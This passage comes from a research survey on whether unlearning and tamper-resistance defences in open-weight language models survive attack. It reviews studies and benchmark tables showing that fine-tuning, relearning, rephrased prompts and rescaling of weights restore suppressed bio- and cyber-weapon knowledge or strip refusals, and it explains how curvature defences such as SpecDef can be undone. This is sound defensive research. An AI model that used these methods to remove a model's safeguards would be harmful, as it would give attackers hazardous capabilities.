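The results were different when they fine-tuned the birthdays into the whole model and then unlearned them. After retraining, models unlearned with gradient difference or wrong answers got fewer than 35% of the held-out birthdays right, compared with 31.2% for a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. RMU still had a high recovery rate. Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. TOFU's biographies are also added by fine-tuning, so it may overstate how well the methods tested on it, including NPO, would remove dangerous knowledge, which mostly comes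 from pretraining.

A failure to recover the held-out facts is weaker evidence than a success, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. Relearning some of the facts would then not expose the rest.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B and offered an explanation for the fast recovery. The activations on the forget set vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share. Unlearning mainly shifts the activations along these directions, and retraining on some of the facts shifts them back for all of them. For a direction with variance σ², the share of the change that T steps of retraining reverse is roughly

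1 − exp(−k·σ²·T)

where k is a positive constant. Changes along high-variance directions therefore disappear within a few steps, while changes along minor directions last much longer. In the experiments, retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions.

The paper's method, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. It worked best on top of two earlier techniques. One is MLP breaking, which resembles circuit breaking but acts on the outputs of the MLP blocks. The other is CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which removes dominant directions from each training update. The table gives per cent accuracy on WMDP-Bio and its cybersecurity counterpart, WMDP-Cyber. The retraining columns show scores on held-out questions.

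| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, retrained | Bio, unlearned | Bio, retrained | MMLU (cyber version / bio version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 (original) | – | 64.0 (original) | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 52.8 / 45.5 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 61.8 / 58.7 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 65.0 / 64.8 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.7 / 64.5 |

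Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and adding MCU to RMU alone barely helped. Still, 26.4% on WMDP-Bio is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model lost almost no general ability. This is roughly the result we would expect from removal, but very good hiding could also produce it, since the formula describes slow recovery along minor directions rather than none. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that retraining could not reliably rebuild those directions even with unlimited steps, but both their argument and the formula rely on a simplified, linear picture of training. The results also come from the method's own developers.

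### Text that doesn't contain the answers

Some researchers have retrained unlearned models on material with little or no connection to the forgotten facts. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), several unlearning methods reduced the accuracy of a three-billion-weight Llama model on the target facts to zero. Fine-tuning on 1,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset then restored some of the knowledge in most of the unlearned models. *BLUR* (2025) reports that retraining on barely relevant text improved answers about the forgotten subject for all three methods tested, though closely related text worked better. Retraining on Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text, also improved the answers slightly.

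The form of the retraining text may matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on sentences structured like the forgotten ones restored more forgotten content than training on sentences about the same topic. Perhaps unlearning methods mainly suppress a way of answering, and training on answers in that form undoes the suppression. That would fit the wrapper hypothesis, since it is hard to see how text without the facts could restore them if they were gone.

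Some unlearning methods fail even without retraining. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested unlearned models with reworded questions about the forgotten facts. Of the models treated with loss-based methods, including NPO, 77–87% still showed signs of the knowledge, because the methods had suppressed only the phrasings used in training.

### When hiding may be enough

Defenders of unlearning can accept much of this evidence and reply that people who can't change the weights still can't reach the hidden knowledge. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models. The provider would apply unlearning to dangerous subjects before serving a model to the public, and would give approved users, such as virologists, the original model. If a customer's hosted fine-tuning brought the knowledge back, the provider could apply unlearning again before the customer used the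 model. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach.

Some evidence supports this view. Li and colleagues tried an automated jailbreak on only two questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity. It worked on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but a model unlearned with CUT still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), rephrased questions, a jailbreak, worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to restore knowledge that gradient ascent had suppressed in one six-billion-weight model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt or trigger recovers it, even if light fine-tuning may bring some of it back. It therefore classes RMU and NPO as erasure, and circuit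 breaking as concealment. So part of the disagreement over removal is about whether the user can train the model.

But the protection against prompts is also uneven. The rephrasing results above required no access to the weights. Deeb and Roger also cite hand-written jailbreaks that worked on RMU models after many automated ones had failed. Simple classifiers trained on RMU models' activations had failed to find the missing knowledge too, so failing to find hidden knowledge in a provider's model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

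### Removing information and controlling outputs

Even complete removal might not give developers what they want. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals of unlearning. Removal eliminates the influence of certain training data on the weights, most surely by retraining without them. Suppression makes the model less likely to produce certain outputs. Most methods for language models aim at suppression, so they may not satisfy a law that requires a company to delete someone's data.

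Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either, because models generalize. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, apparently because the training data include holiday photographs from Disney parks. A user can also put missing information into the prompt and have the model reason from it.

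A developer can delete a particular paper on designing viruses from the training data, but can't delete the ability to work out how to make a toxic molecule in the same way, because no definite set of documents contains it. A model may be able to piece that ability together from ordinary chemistry, and deleting enough chemistry to prevent this would also make the model less useful to chemists. The held-out-fact experiments can't show how often models rebuild abilities this way, because they require facts that nobody could infer from the rest of the training data. Deeb and Roger note that their test does not cover general capabilities such as writing code.

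## How well do altered weights hold up under independent tests?

Most favourable results for altered weights come from the researchers who designed the methods and chose the attacks to test them. Since late 2024, other groups have attacked many of the same defences. The defences usually did much worse in these tests, and some had damaged the models more than their developers had reported.

### Re-testing TAR and RepNoise

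Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and RepNoise, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. They chose these two because the developers had stated clearly what each defence should withstand. They attacked the models the developers had released, and mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed the defences could resist.

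Repeating the attacks was enough to break both defences. The original test code for RepNoise presented the training examples in the same order every time, so each attack ended the same way. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, but a single run could not show how wide that range was. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2 after the same attack.

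The same thing happened with TAR. Its developers reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that the third brought the WMDP-Bio score back to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the most successful run of each raised the score above 60%, not far below the original model's score. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a defence that works in four runs out of five has in effect failed.

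The results also depended on the training software. The RepNoise and TAR teams had each written their own fine-tuning code. Replacing it with a widely used standard library made the attacks more reliable and left the RepNoise model as vulnerable as the undefended one. Small changes to the training schedule also made attacks on TAR more consistent. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, because the gradients are so large that the updates wreck the model. If so, an attack that gets through those steps meets little further resistance.

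Averages hid some of the failures. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined gave an average over 28 attacks, but 20 of them were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke TAR even in the developers' own tests, so those results barely affected the average. Attackers are more likely to pick whatever works than to choose settings at random, which makes the average less informative.

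A low score on WMDP-Bio can also be misleading. Evaluators usually check which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. On this measure, the first released TAR model scored close to chance. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies, the model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

The developers had meanwhile found a fault in their training data and released a corrected model without this weakness. But the corrected model often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama. Its MMLU score fell by only about 11 points, so that test alone would have revealed little of this damage. The corrected model also complied with more harmful requests on other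 subjects, following 18.8% of the HEx-PHI instructions, up from 4.3%.

Neither defence removed what it was supposed to. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on its own retain set, which should contain none of the forgotten material, largely restored its WMDP-Bio score. Researchers have found the same pattern with ordinary unlearning.

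### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight checkpoints during training with each method and added the public TAR model, for 65 models in all. They tested these models with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or activations. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples.

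To choose the best version for each method, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

[(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − W_chance)

W is the original model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, U is its average on three general tests, and W′ and U′ are the same quantities after unlearning. W_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. The original model scores 0, and a model that falls to chance on WMDP-Bio but keeps its average on the general tests scores 1. The table shows the best version for each of six methods, including the unlearning method ELM (erasure of language memory). The last column shows results on a test of longer conversational answers.

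| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

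Circuit breaking had the highest unlearning score, 0.96, but lost almost all of its effect within 16 fine-tuning steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points. TAR was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its score by more than ten points. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, which gave it an unlearning score of 0.09. Che and colleagues do not consider its resistance much of an achievement.

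The prompt attacks did far less damage than the tampering attacks, which supports the case for unlearning in closed models. Fine-tuning tests are also useful for those models because they give a cautious estimate of what a new prompt attack might achieve. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also tried prompt attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65.

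All of these models derive from a single Llama model. Che and colleagues trained most of them, so the methods' developers might have achieved better results. But the team included developers of RepNoise and ELM, who had no obvious reason to make their own methods look bad.

### TamperBench's search for the worst case

Most tests of refusals use a handful of attack settings, whereas *TamperBench* (Hossain and colleagues) searches for the most damaging settings. Six of its nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful material in different ways, and two fine-tune it on harmless data. The ninth changes the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

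The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from StrongREJECT, an existing test. A language model judges whether each reply is a refusal and, if it isn't, how specific and convincing it is. A tested model that agrees to everything but gives vague or incoherent answers therefore scores lower than one that gives detailed help.

The attacks also had to stay within the limit on lost ability, which allowed a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to fall by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B had dropped from 59% to 18% on that test. MMLU-Pro can't cover every ability, but it was a reasonable guide to other abilities. When scores on it fell by a tenth or more, scores on tests of conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions each fell by as much in 79–89% of cases.

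Every one of the 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The five defended models, all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, included one with circuit breaking and one with TAR. Most of these defences made little difference, and the two that did relatively better have clear drawbacks:

- CRL (contrastive representation learning), an extension of circuit breaking, helped against accidental damage. After harmless fine-tuning, its average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85. Two of CRL's developers also worked on *TamperBench*, so this is not a fully independent result.
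- TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of its answers were merely in the wrong format, but allowing for that raised its score only to 24%.

TAR's benefit also depends on which judge scores the models. Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a smaller model trained to imitate the main judge, and the TAR model averaged 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Even so, the limit on how much ability a model may lose is measured from that model's own starting point, so an attacker who defeats TAR ends up with a much less capable model than one who starts from the ordinary Llama.

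The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the developers' default settings. Booster, CRL and two other methods left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. T-Vaccine (the version of Vaccine that disturbs only selected layers) and a method called CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, yet the attacked models averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

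This part of the study may be unfair to some of the methods. Ordinary training on CTRL's data damaged general ability as much as CTRL did, so the data or the settings may be the cause. T-Vaccine's developers measured performance only after a customer's fine-tuning, and the method may not be meant to produce a useful model before that.

Larger models were no safer. Under the same kind of attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83, where a higher score is less safe. All of these results concern refusals, so they don't show how well a model resists relearning dangerous knowledge.

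### How long relearning takes

Rosati and colleagues tested relearning in their 2026 paper on convergence rates. They took models that other teams had released, fine-tuned them on questions from WMDP-Bio, and counted the steps until accuracy on other questions from the same test passed 60%. They did three runs at each of five learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps, and "510+" means the model had not reached 60% by step 510, when training stopped.

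| Model | Starting score | Lowest rate | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510+ | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510+ | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 510+ | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
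| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510+ | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510+ | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, most of the defences seem to work. TAR was still at 30.7% after 510 steps. But the attacker chooses the learning rate, and at the four higher rates every defence failed, usually within 100 steps. TAR lasted three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model. RepNoise, designed to resist fine-tuning, lasted about as long as RMU, which has no special protection against it.

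The rows are hard to compare because the models started from different scores. The undefended model had to gain only 12 points to pass 60%, while the RMU model had to gain 34. At the highest rate, the undefended model took 10 steps and the RMU model took 23, so the RMU model gained more points per step. We would expect this if the knowledge was still there. But starting scores don't fully explain how quickly the models recovered, since the ELM model started lowest and was among the quickest.

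The training and test questions also came from the same set, and the 60% target is well above the undefended model's starting score. Reaching it must therefore involve some new learning or practice with the format, as well as recovery of old knowledge. Deeb and Roger's experiment separates recovery from new learning better because it tests the model on held-out facts. Two of the averages (300 for circuit breaking and 223 for gradient difference) are particularly uncertain because each includes at least one run that ended below 60%.

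The paper also gives the base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one place and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in another. The discrepancy probably matters little, since an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed 93 steps at the lowest rate and 16 at the highest, much like the undefended model in the table.

TAR and gradient difference lasted longest, but they were also the two methods that left Che and colleagues' models barely able to converse. Some of the extra steps may have gone into repairing this general damage. If so, the step count overstates how well these methods prevent recovery of the dangerous knowledge itself.

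Rosati and colleagues also attacked refusals, counting the training steps until more than 60% of answers to harmful questions were harmful. At the four higher learning rates, the undefended model took 40 to 96 steps, TAR 46 to 103, and RepNoise 63 to 216. RepNoise did better on this task, which its developers built it for. But the released RepNoise model is built on the older Llama-2, so some of the difference may come from the base model.

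Rosati led the development of RepNoise, so neither of the RepNoise results here comes from an outsider. The 2026 paper also proposes a new defence, based on the spectrum of the weights, so its authors have some reason to stress the failures of earlier ones. Its findings are nevertheless consistent with those of other groups. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that TAR and SEAM suppress harmful knowledge but leave it intact, although TAR held up better than SEAM.

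### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Defenders of these methods can reply that a safeguard may be worth having even if someone can eventually break it. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases. They compare such defences to safes with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know what the rating means and don't expect the safe to hold forever.

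The best evidence for this reply comes from a weaker attack in *TamperBench*, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. This attack is closer to what Booster's developers had in mind. With settings tuned by Hossain and colleagues, Booster reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A tuned version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Defences like these could help a host whose customers upload a few harmful examples.

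However, the researchers had tuned the defences against this same attack, and all the scores were still at least 0.82 against the full-strength one. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the protection from four immunization methods, tested mostly on image models, weakened substantially when the real attacker differed from the one simulated in training.

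Anyone relying on these defences to make tampering harder also needs to know roughly how much harder, and developers' own figures have been unreliable. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. In tests by outsiders, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. TAR's developers at first claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but in Rosati and colleagues' relearning test it lasted between 66 and 126 steps at all but the lowest learning rate.

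Each of those steps used six questions, so 66 steps require only about 400 questions. At the four higher learning rates, the 48,000 steps of simulated attack in TAR's training added roughly 50 to 100 steps of resistance. None of the defences in these tests makes an attack take anywhere near the resources needed to build a model from scratch.

A safeguard that is only modestly difficult to remove may still prevent accidents and deter people with little skill or money. Rosati and colleagues think that even substantial difficulty would not stop a state from removing safeguards to develop weapons. With open weights, a safeguard also has to be removed only once, because whoever removes it can publish the altered model for anyone to download.

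## Can altering the weights ever guarantee resistance?

A test can only show that a defence survived the attacks someone tried. To guarantee resistance, a developer would need a proof that harmful training must take at least a certain number of steps, no matter who runs it. Several groups have looked for such a proof using the mathematics of how quickly training reduces a loss.

### Curvature and training speed

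Fine-tuning uses variants of gradient descent, which repeats one update:

new θ = θ − η·∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size, or learning rate. Training is slow when η is very small. If η is too large, each update overshoots the lowest point and lands at a higher loss on the other side, so training diverges.

The largest workable step depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The Hessian, the huge table of second derivatives that SEAM avoids calculating, describes this curvature in every direction. If σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures, steps larger than 2/σ_max diverge, and 1/σ_max is the standard safe choice. The condition number, κ = σ_max/σ_min, measures how uneven the curvature is. When κ is large, steps small enough for the most curved direction are far too short for the flattest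 one.

A loss with only two weights, a and b, shows the effect:

L = ½(10a² + b²)

The minimum is at a = b = 0. The curvature is 10 along a and 1 along b, so κ = 10. With a step size of 1/10, the first step removes the error in a, but the error in b shrinks by only a tenth per step, so cutting it a thousandfold takes 66 steps. If we replace the 10 with 1,000, the step size has to fall to 1/1,000, and the same reduction in b takes about 6,900 steps. A developer who could give the loss for harmful training this curvature would multiply the number of steps an attacker needs by about a hundred.

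But the difficulty depends on the units we choose for each variable. If we change only the units of a, by defining c = √1000·a, the loss becomes ½(c² + b²). Now κ = 1, and a single step of size 1 reaches the minimum. An attacker who finds the right units can train as fast as if there were no defence.

### Raising the condition number

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* builds a defence on a standard result. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, then after t steps of gradient descent the squared distance to the best weights is at most

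(1 − 1/κ)^t

times what it was at the start. The paper's theory covers an attacker who keeps the developer's feature extractor (the part of a model that turns an input into useful numbers) and trains a simple linear classifier on top. If the extractor is a matrix θ, the Hessian for the classifier is θᵀKθ, where K describes how the attacker's data vary. The developer looks for a θ that makes κ large for harmful data and small for ordinary data. This isn't always possible. If the two datasets vary along the same directions in the same order of importance, no θ can do both.

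The method adds two penalties to the usual training loss, one to raise the harmful task's condition number and one to lower the ordinary task's. Each penalty provably does this on its own if the steps are small enough, but the proof doesn't cover using both together with the loss. The method worked fairly well in experiments. On a house-price dataset, the harmful task's condition number rose about 19-fold and the ordinary task's fell to about a nineteenth. For image-recognition networks, the harmful task's condition number rose between 2.4-fold and 21-fold. One network's accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4% in the worse of two tests, while another's rose slightly.

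None of these attackers retrained the feature extractor. In the linear case, they could skip it and train on the raw data, since the definition of an immunized model only requires the harmful task to be harder with the extractor than on the raw data. An attacker on a deep network does need the extractor, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it too.

### Why a large condition number is not enough

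The formula above gives an upper limit on how far training still has to go. A large κ makes this limit weak, and training can progress much faster than it implies. In the two-weight example with κ = 1,000, suppose training starts at a = b = 1, where the loss is 500.5. One step removes the error in a and lowers the loss to 0.5, which is enough for an attacker who cares mostly about a, even though b has hardly moved.

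*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* therefore adds a lower bound on the remaining harmful loss. Keeping this bound high requires a large κ and small harmful gradients along the attacker's path, so the released weights should sit on a plateau where the harmful loss is high but almost flat. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere and that every training step uses the whole dataset, and neither is true of ordinary language-model training.

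The paper's method, BECON, adds a plateau term and two curvature terms to safety training. The plateau term, like Booster's, penalizes the gain from a single harmful training step. The curvature terms are meant to raise the largest curvature and lower the smallest. Since the Hessian is too big to calculate, BECON divides harmful examples into small groups and uses the largest and smallest squared gradients among the groups as rough substitutes.

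Flatness seems to account for most of the resistance. When a fifth of a customer's 1,000 examples were harmful, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time after ordinary safety training. The curvature terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and all three together to 3.7%.

BECON also slowed relearning. Three passes of retraining on forgotten material raised the WMDP-Bio accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO from 26% to 51%, but with BECON added, accuracy stayed at 26%. In a different test, retraining on 60 examples raised accuracy to 63% without BECON and 36% with it.

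With open weights and purely harmful data, the protection eventually failed. After five passes over the data, the BECON model gave harmful answers 1.0% of the time, compared with 13.0% for RepNoise and 42.6% for TAR. After 20 passes, BECON's rate had reached 27.5%, worse than RepNoise's, and after 100 all three were between 52% and 56%. A fivefold increase in the learning rate raised BECON's 1.0% to 34.3%. Rosati and colleagues had warned of this problem in their February 2026 paper on convergence rates, because flat regions let an attacker take larger steps. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* itself describes the method as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. The method also made the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks, including a loss of 4.6 points on a test of school science questions.

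### SpecDef: the same outputs with far more curvature

Rosati and colleagues tried to raise the largest curvature so high that no useful step size would remain. Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), uses the fact that very different weights can produce identical outputs.

Suppose a model multiplies its input x by two weights, u and v. The pairs (1, 1) and (0.001, 1,000) give the same output. But for a squared-error loss and x = 1, the curvature along u is v², which rises from 1 for the first pair to a million for the second, while the curvature along v falls from 1 to a millionth. With the second pair, a step size small enough for u is far too small to make useful progress along v.

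In a language model, the weights form matrices. Each matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Parts of the Hessian are products of matrices, A·B·C, in which B is one of the model's own weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues prove that

σ_max ≥ σ(A)·σ₁(B)·σ(C)·c₁·c₂

where σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of B, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two matrices, and c₁ and c₂ are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how well the matrices' main directions line up. Unless one of the other factors is zero, raising σ₁(B) far enough makes the curvature as large as the developer likes.

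SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor α, then inserts an extra layer beside each matrix to cancel the effect on the output. In the main language-model experiments, SpecDef altered the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers. SpecDef requires no training, and altering ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 20 billion weights, took less than 15 seconds.

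The table shows attacks on versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The relearning attack targeted a model unlearned with ELM that scored 20% on WMDP-Bio before the attack. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1. Each range covers average final scores at five learning rates.

| Multiplier α | WMDP-Bio accuracy after relearning | Harmfulness after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 62–66% | 0.62–0.75 |
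| 1,000 | 22–42% | 0.25–0.67 |
| 10,000 | 19–22% | 0.16–0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 18–22% | 0.02–0.04 |

With the multiplier α set to 10,000, every relearning run diverged, even at the low learning rate where other defences had seemed to work. Stopping harmful fine-tuning required a multiplier of one million. On GPT-OSS-20B, a multiplier of 10,000 made every run diverge at all three learning rates tested.

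Too small a multiplier can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning of the Llama model normally took 293 steps to reach the attacker's target. With α = 1,000, the runs ended after 33 steps on average, with slightly higher harmfulness than normal. Many training programs adjust step sizes automatically and can benefit from the larger gradients as long as training stays stable. Programs that estimate curvature didn't get around SpecDef at high multipliers, although it took an α of 100,000 to make the most successful of them, Muon, diverge in every run.

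Rosati and colleagues stopped a run and counted it as diverged when the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled, so their results don't show whether the model might have recovered with more training.

### What SpecDef costs

SpecDef barely affects the model's answers. Even with α at a billion, scores on four general tests changed by at most one point, while TAR caused double-digit losses.

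The bigger drawback is that SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, whether harmful or harmless. A hospital that wanted to train the model on its discharge notes would fail just as an attacker would. SpecDef therefore doesn't meet the optional condition that a defended model should remain trainable. Rosati and colleagues suggest tying the extra curvature to particular kinds of data, and a July 2026 follow-up from the same group takes up this idea.

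The added layers also take up memory. When the researchers altered every layer of a small model, it grew from 360 million weights to 876 million. As an attack, they tried storing the altered weights at lower precision, which immediately made the model numerically unstable. People often lower the precision to run open-weight models on cheaper hardware, so the instability would presumably affect ordinary users too.

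### The limit theorem

SpecDef changes units, much as we did with a and c, so an attacker who knows about the change can reverse it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether hiding the change better would help. They prove that a broad class of such defences has the same weakness.

Their argument starts by assuming that the inputs have a limited size and that the fixed operations between weight matrices don't magnify signals by much, which they argue is roughly true of standard architectures. Under these assumptions, a developer who wants to raise curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same has to do it through the weight matrices.

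The second theorem limits what this can achieve. Suppose the model has n weight matrices, and M is the largest singular value in any of them. For any whole number k, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)·n linear layers. If M is a million, k = 2 brings it down to 1,000 and k = 3 to 100. The attacker's cost grows in proportion to k, but the developer has to square M to make the attacker double k. Raising the multiplier from a thousand to a million therefore only doubles the k that the attacker needs.

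Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of harmful fine-tuning, and measured how much restoring fast training enlarged and slowed the model. With α at 100,000, the model had to be about four times as large. With α at ten million, it needed about ten times as many weights, each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which many consumer graphics cards have. A tenfold increase in size would be a more serious obstacle with a large model, but a few dozen slow steps still take far less computation than pretraining. On the Llama model, the researchers had enough computing power to try this on only one altered layer. Three added layers were enough to bring relearning back to 61% accuracy in 30 steps, even with α at a billion.

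Under the theorem, an attacker can remove the extra curvature. To conclude that nobody can secure a model by slowing down training, Rosati and colleagues also have to rule out other ways of slowing it. A developer might look for weights where training gets stuck at a high harmful loss, but such traps seem to be rare, finding them is computationally very hard, and some training methods can escape them. Moving the weights further from harmful solutions has not worked well either. These arguments from earlier research are reasonable but weaker than the theorem.

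### Safety without attackers, security against them

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from a security regime, in which somebody is. Hossain and colleagues similarly distinguish accidental from malicious tampering. The limit theorem matters little in the safety regime, because a company that wants a better customer-service bot won't enlarge its model tenfold to remove a safeguard. Slower training could prevent accidental damage to refusals. It could also help when a model trained with rewards starts learning unsafe ways to score well.

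SpecDef fits this regime poorly because it prevents accidents during fine-tuning by making fine-tuning impossible. It suits a developer who doesn't want anyone to adapt the model. A version that blocked only harmful training would be much more useful, even if it couldn't guarantee resistance to attackers.

In the security regime, the attacker knows the defence and has the resources to remove it, so by the theorem, slowing the attacker's training cannot guarantee resistance. Even this regime doesn't cover attackers who train a new model on the released model's outputs.

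### Defences that don't depend on slow training

The theorem doesn't cover defences that work in some other way, such as removing the harmful information altogether so that there is nothing for an attacker to recover faster. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removal alone doesn't guarantee resistance.

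The paper's simplest counterexample has one weight, a. The input X is either +1 or −1, the answer the attacker wants is X itself, and the model's activation is a·X. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so the activation is always zero. Its mutual information with the answer is therefore also zero, meaning nobody could read the answer from it. But one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then right every time. It can relearn the answer immediately because the input already contains it.

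This weakens the formal case for RepNoise, which aims to remove all information about harmful text from a model's activations. Such a defence may still slow an attacker down, but removing the information doesn't prove that it will. The proof also applies to models that never saw the harmful data.

The units problem also applies here. Rosati and colleagues took a very small language model after unlearning and rescaled some of its weights without changing its outputs or activations. Recovery then took 25 steps instead of 280, though they compared the two in only one run. Any guaranteed minimum number of steps has to hold for the fastest-recovering version an attacker can reach by rescaling, and a test of the released weights may be a poor guide to that version.

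*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes another approach, which tries to block the gradients from harmful examples so that those examples don't change the weights. In principle, extra training steps then wouldn't help an attacker. But the protection can fail once some harmful examples get through, and one of the paper's tests began with a threshold that blocked 95% of them. An attacker who has the weights could also try to remove the blocking mechanism.

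In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues turn instead to conventional computer security, such as hardware that checks what software is running, or encryption that lets people use a model without reading its weights. These methods would control access to the weights rather than change how they respond to training. A developer who relied on them would no longer be releasing an open-weight model in the usual sense.

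## Can a fine-tuning run be constrained so that safety survives it?

The defences described so far are meant to control training that someone else will run, perhaps intending to defeat them. A company adapting a model for its own use, or a host doing it for a customer, usually wants the model to stay safe and can change the loss, the examples or even the activations during the run. The hard part is preventing harmful changes without also preventing the ones the customer is paying for.

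### Staying close to a reference model

A KL anchor adds one term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

L = L_task + λ · KL(trained model, reference model)

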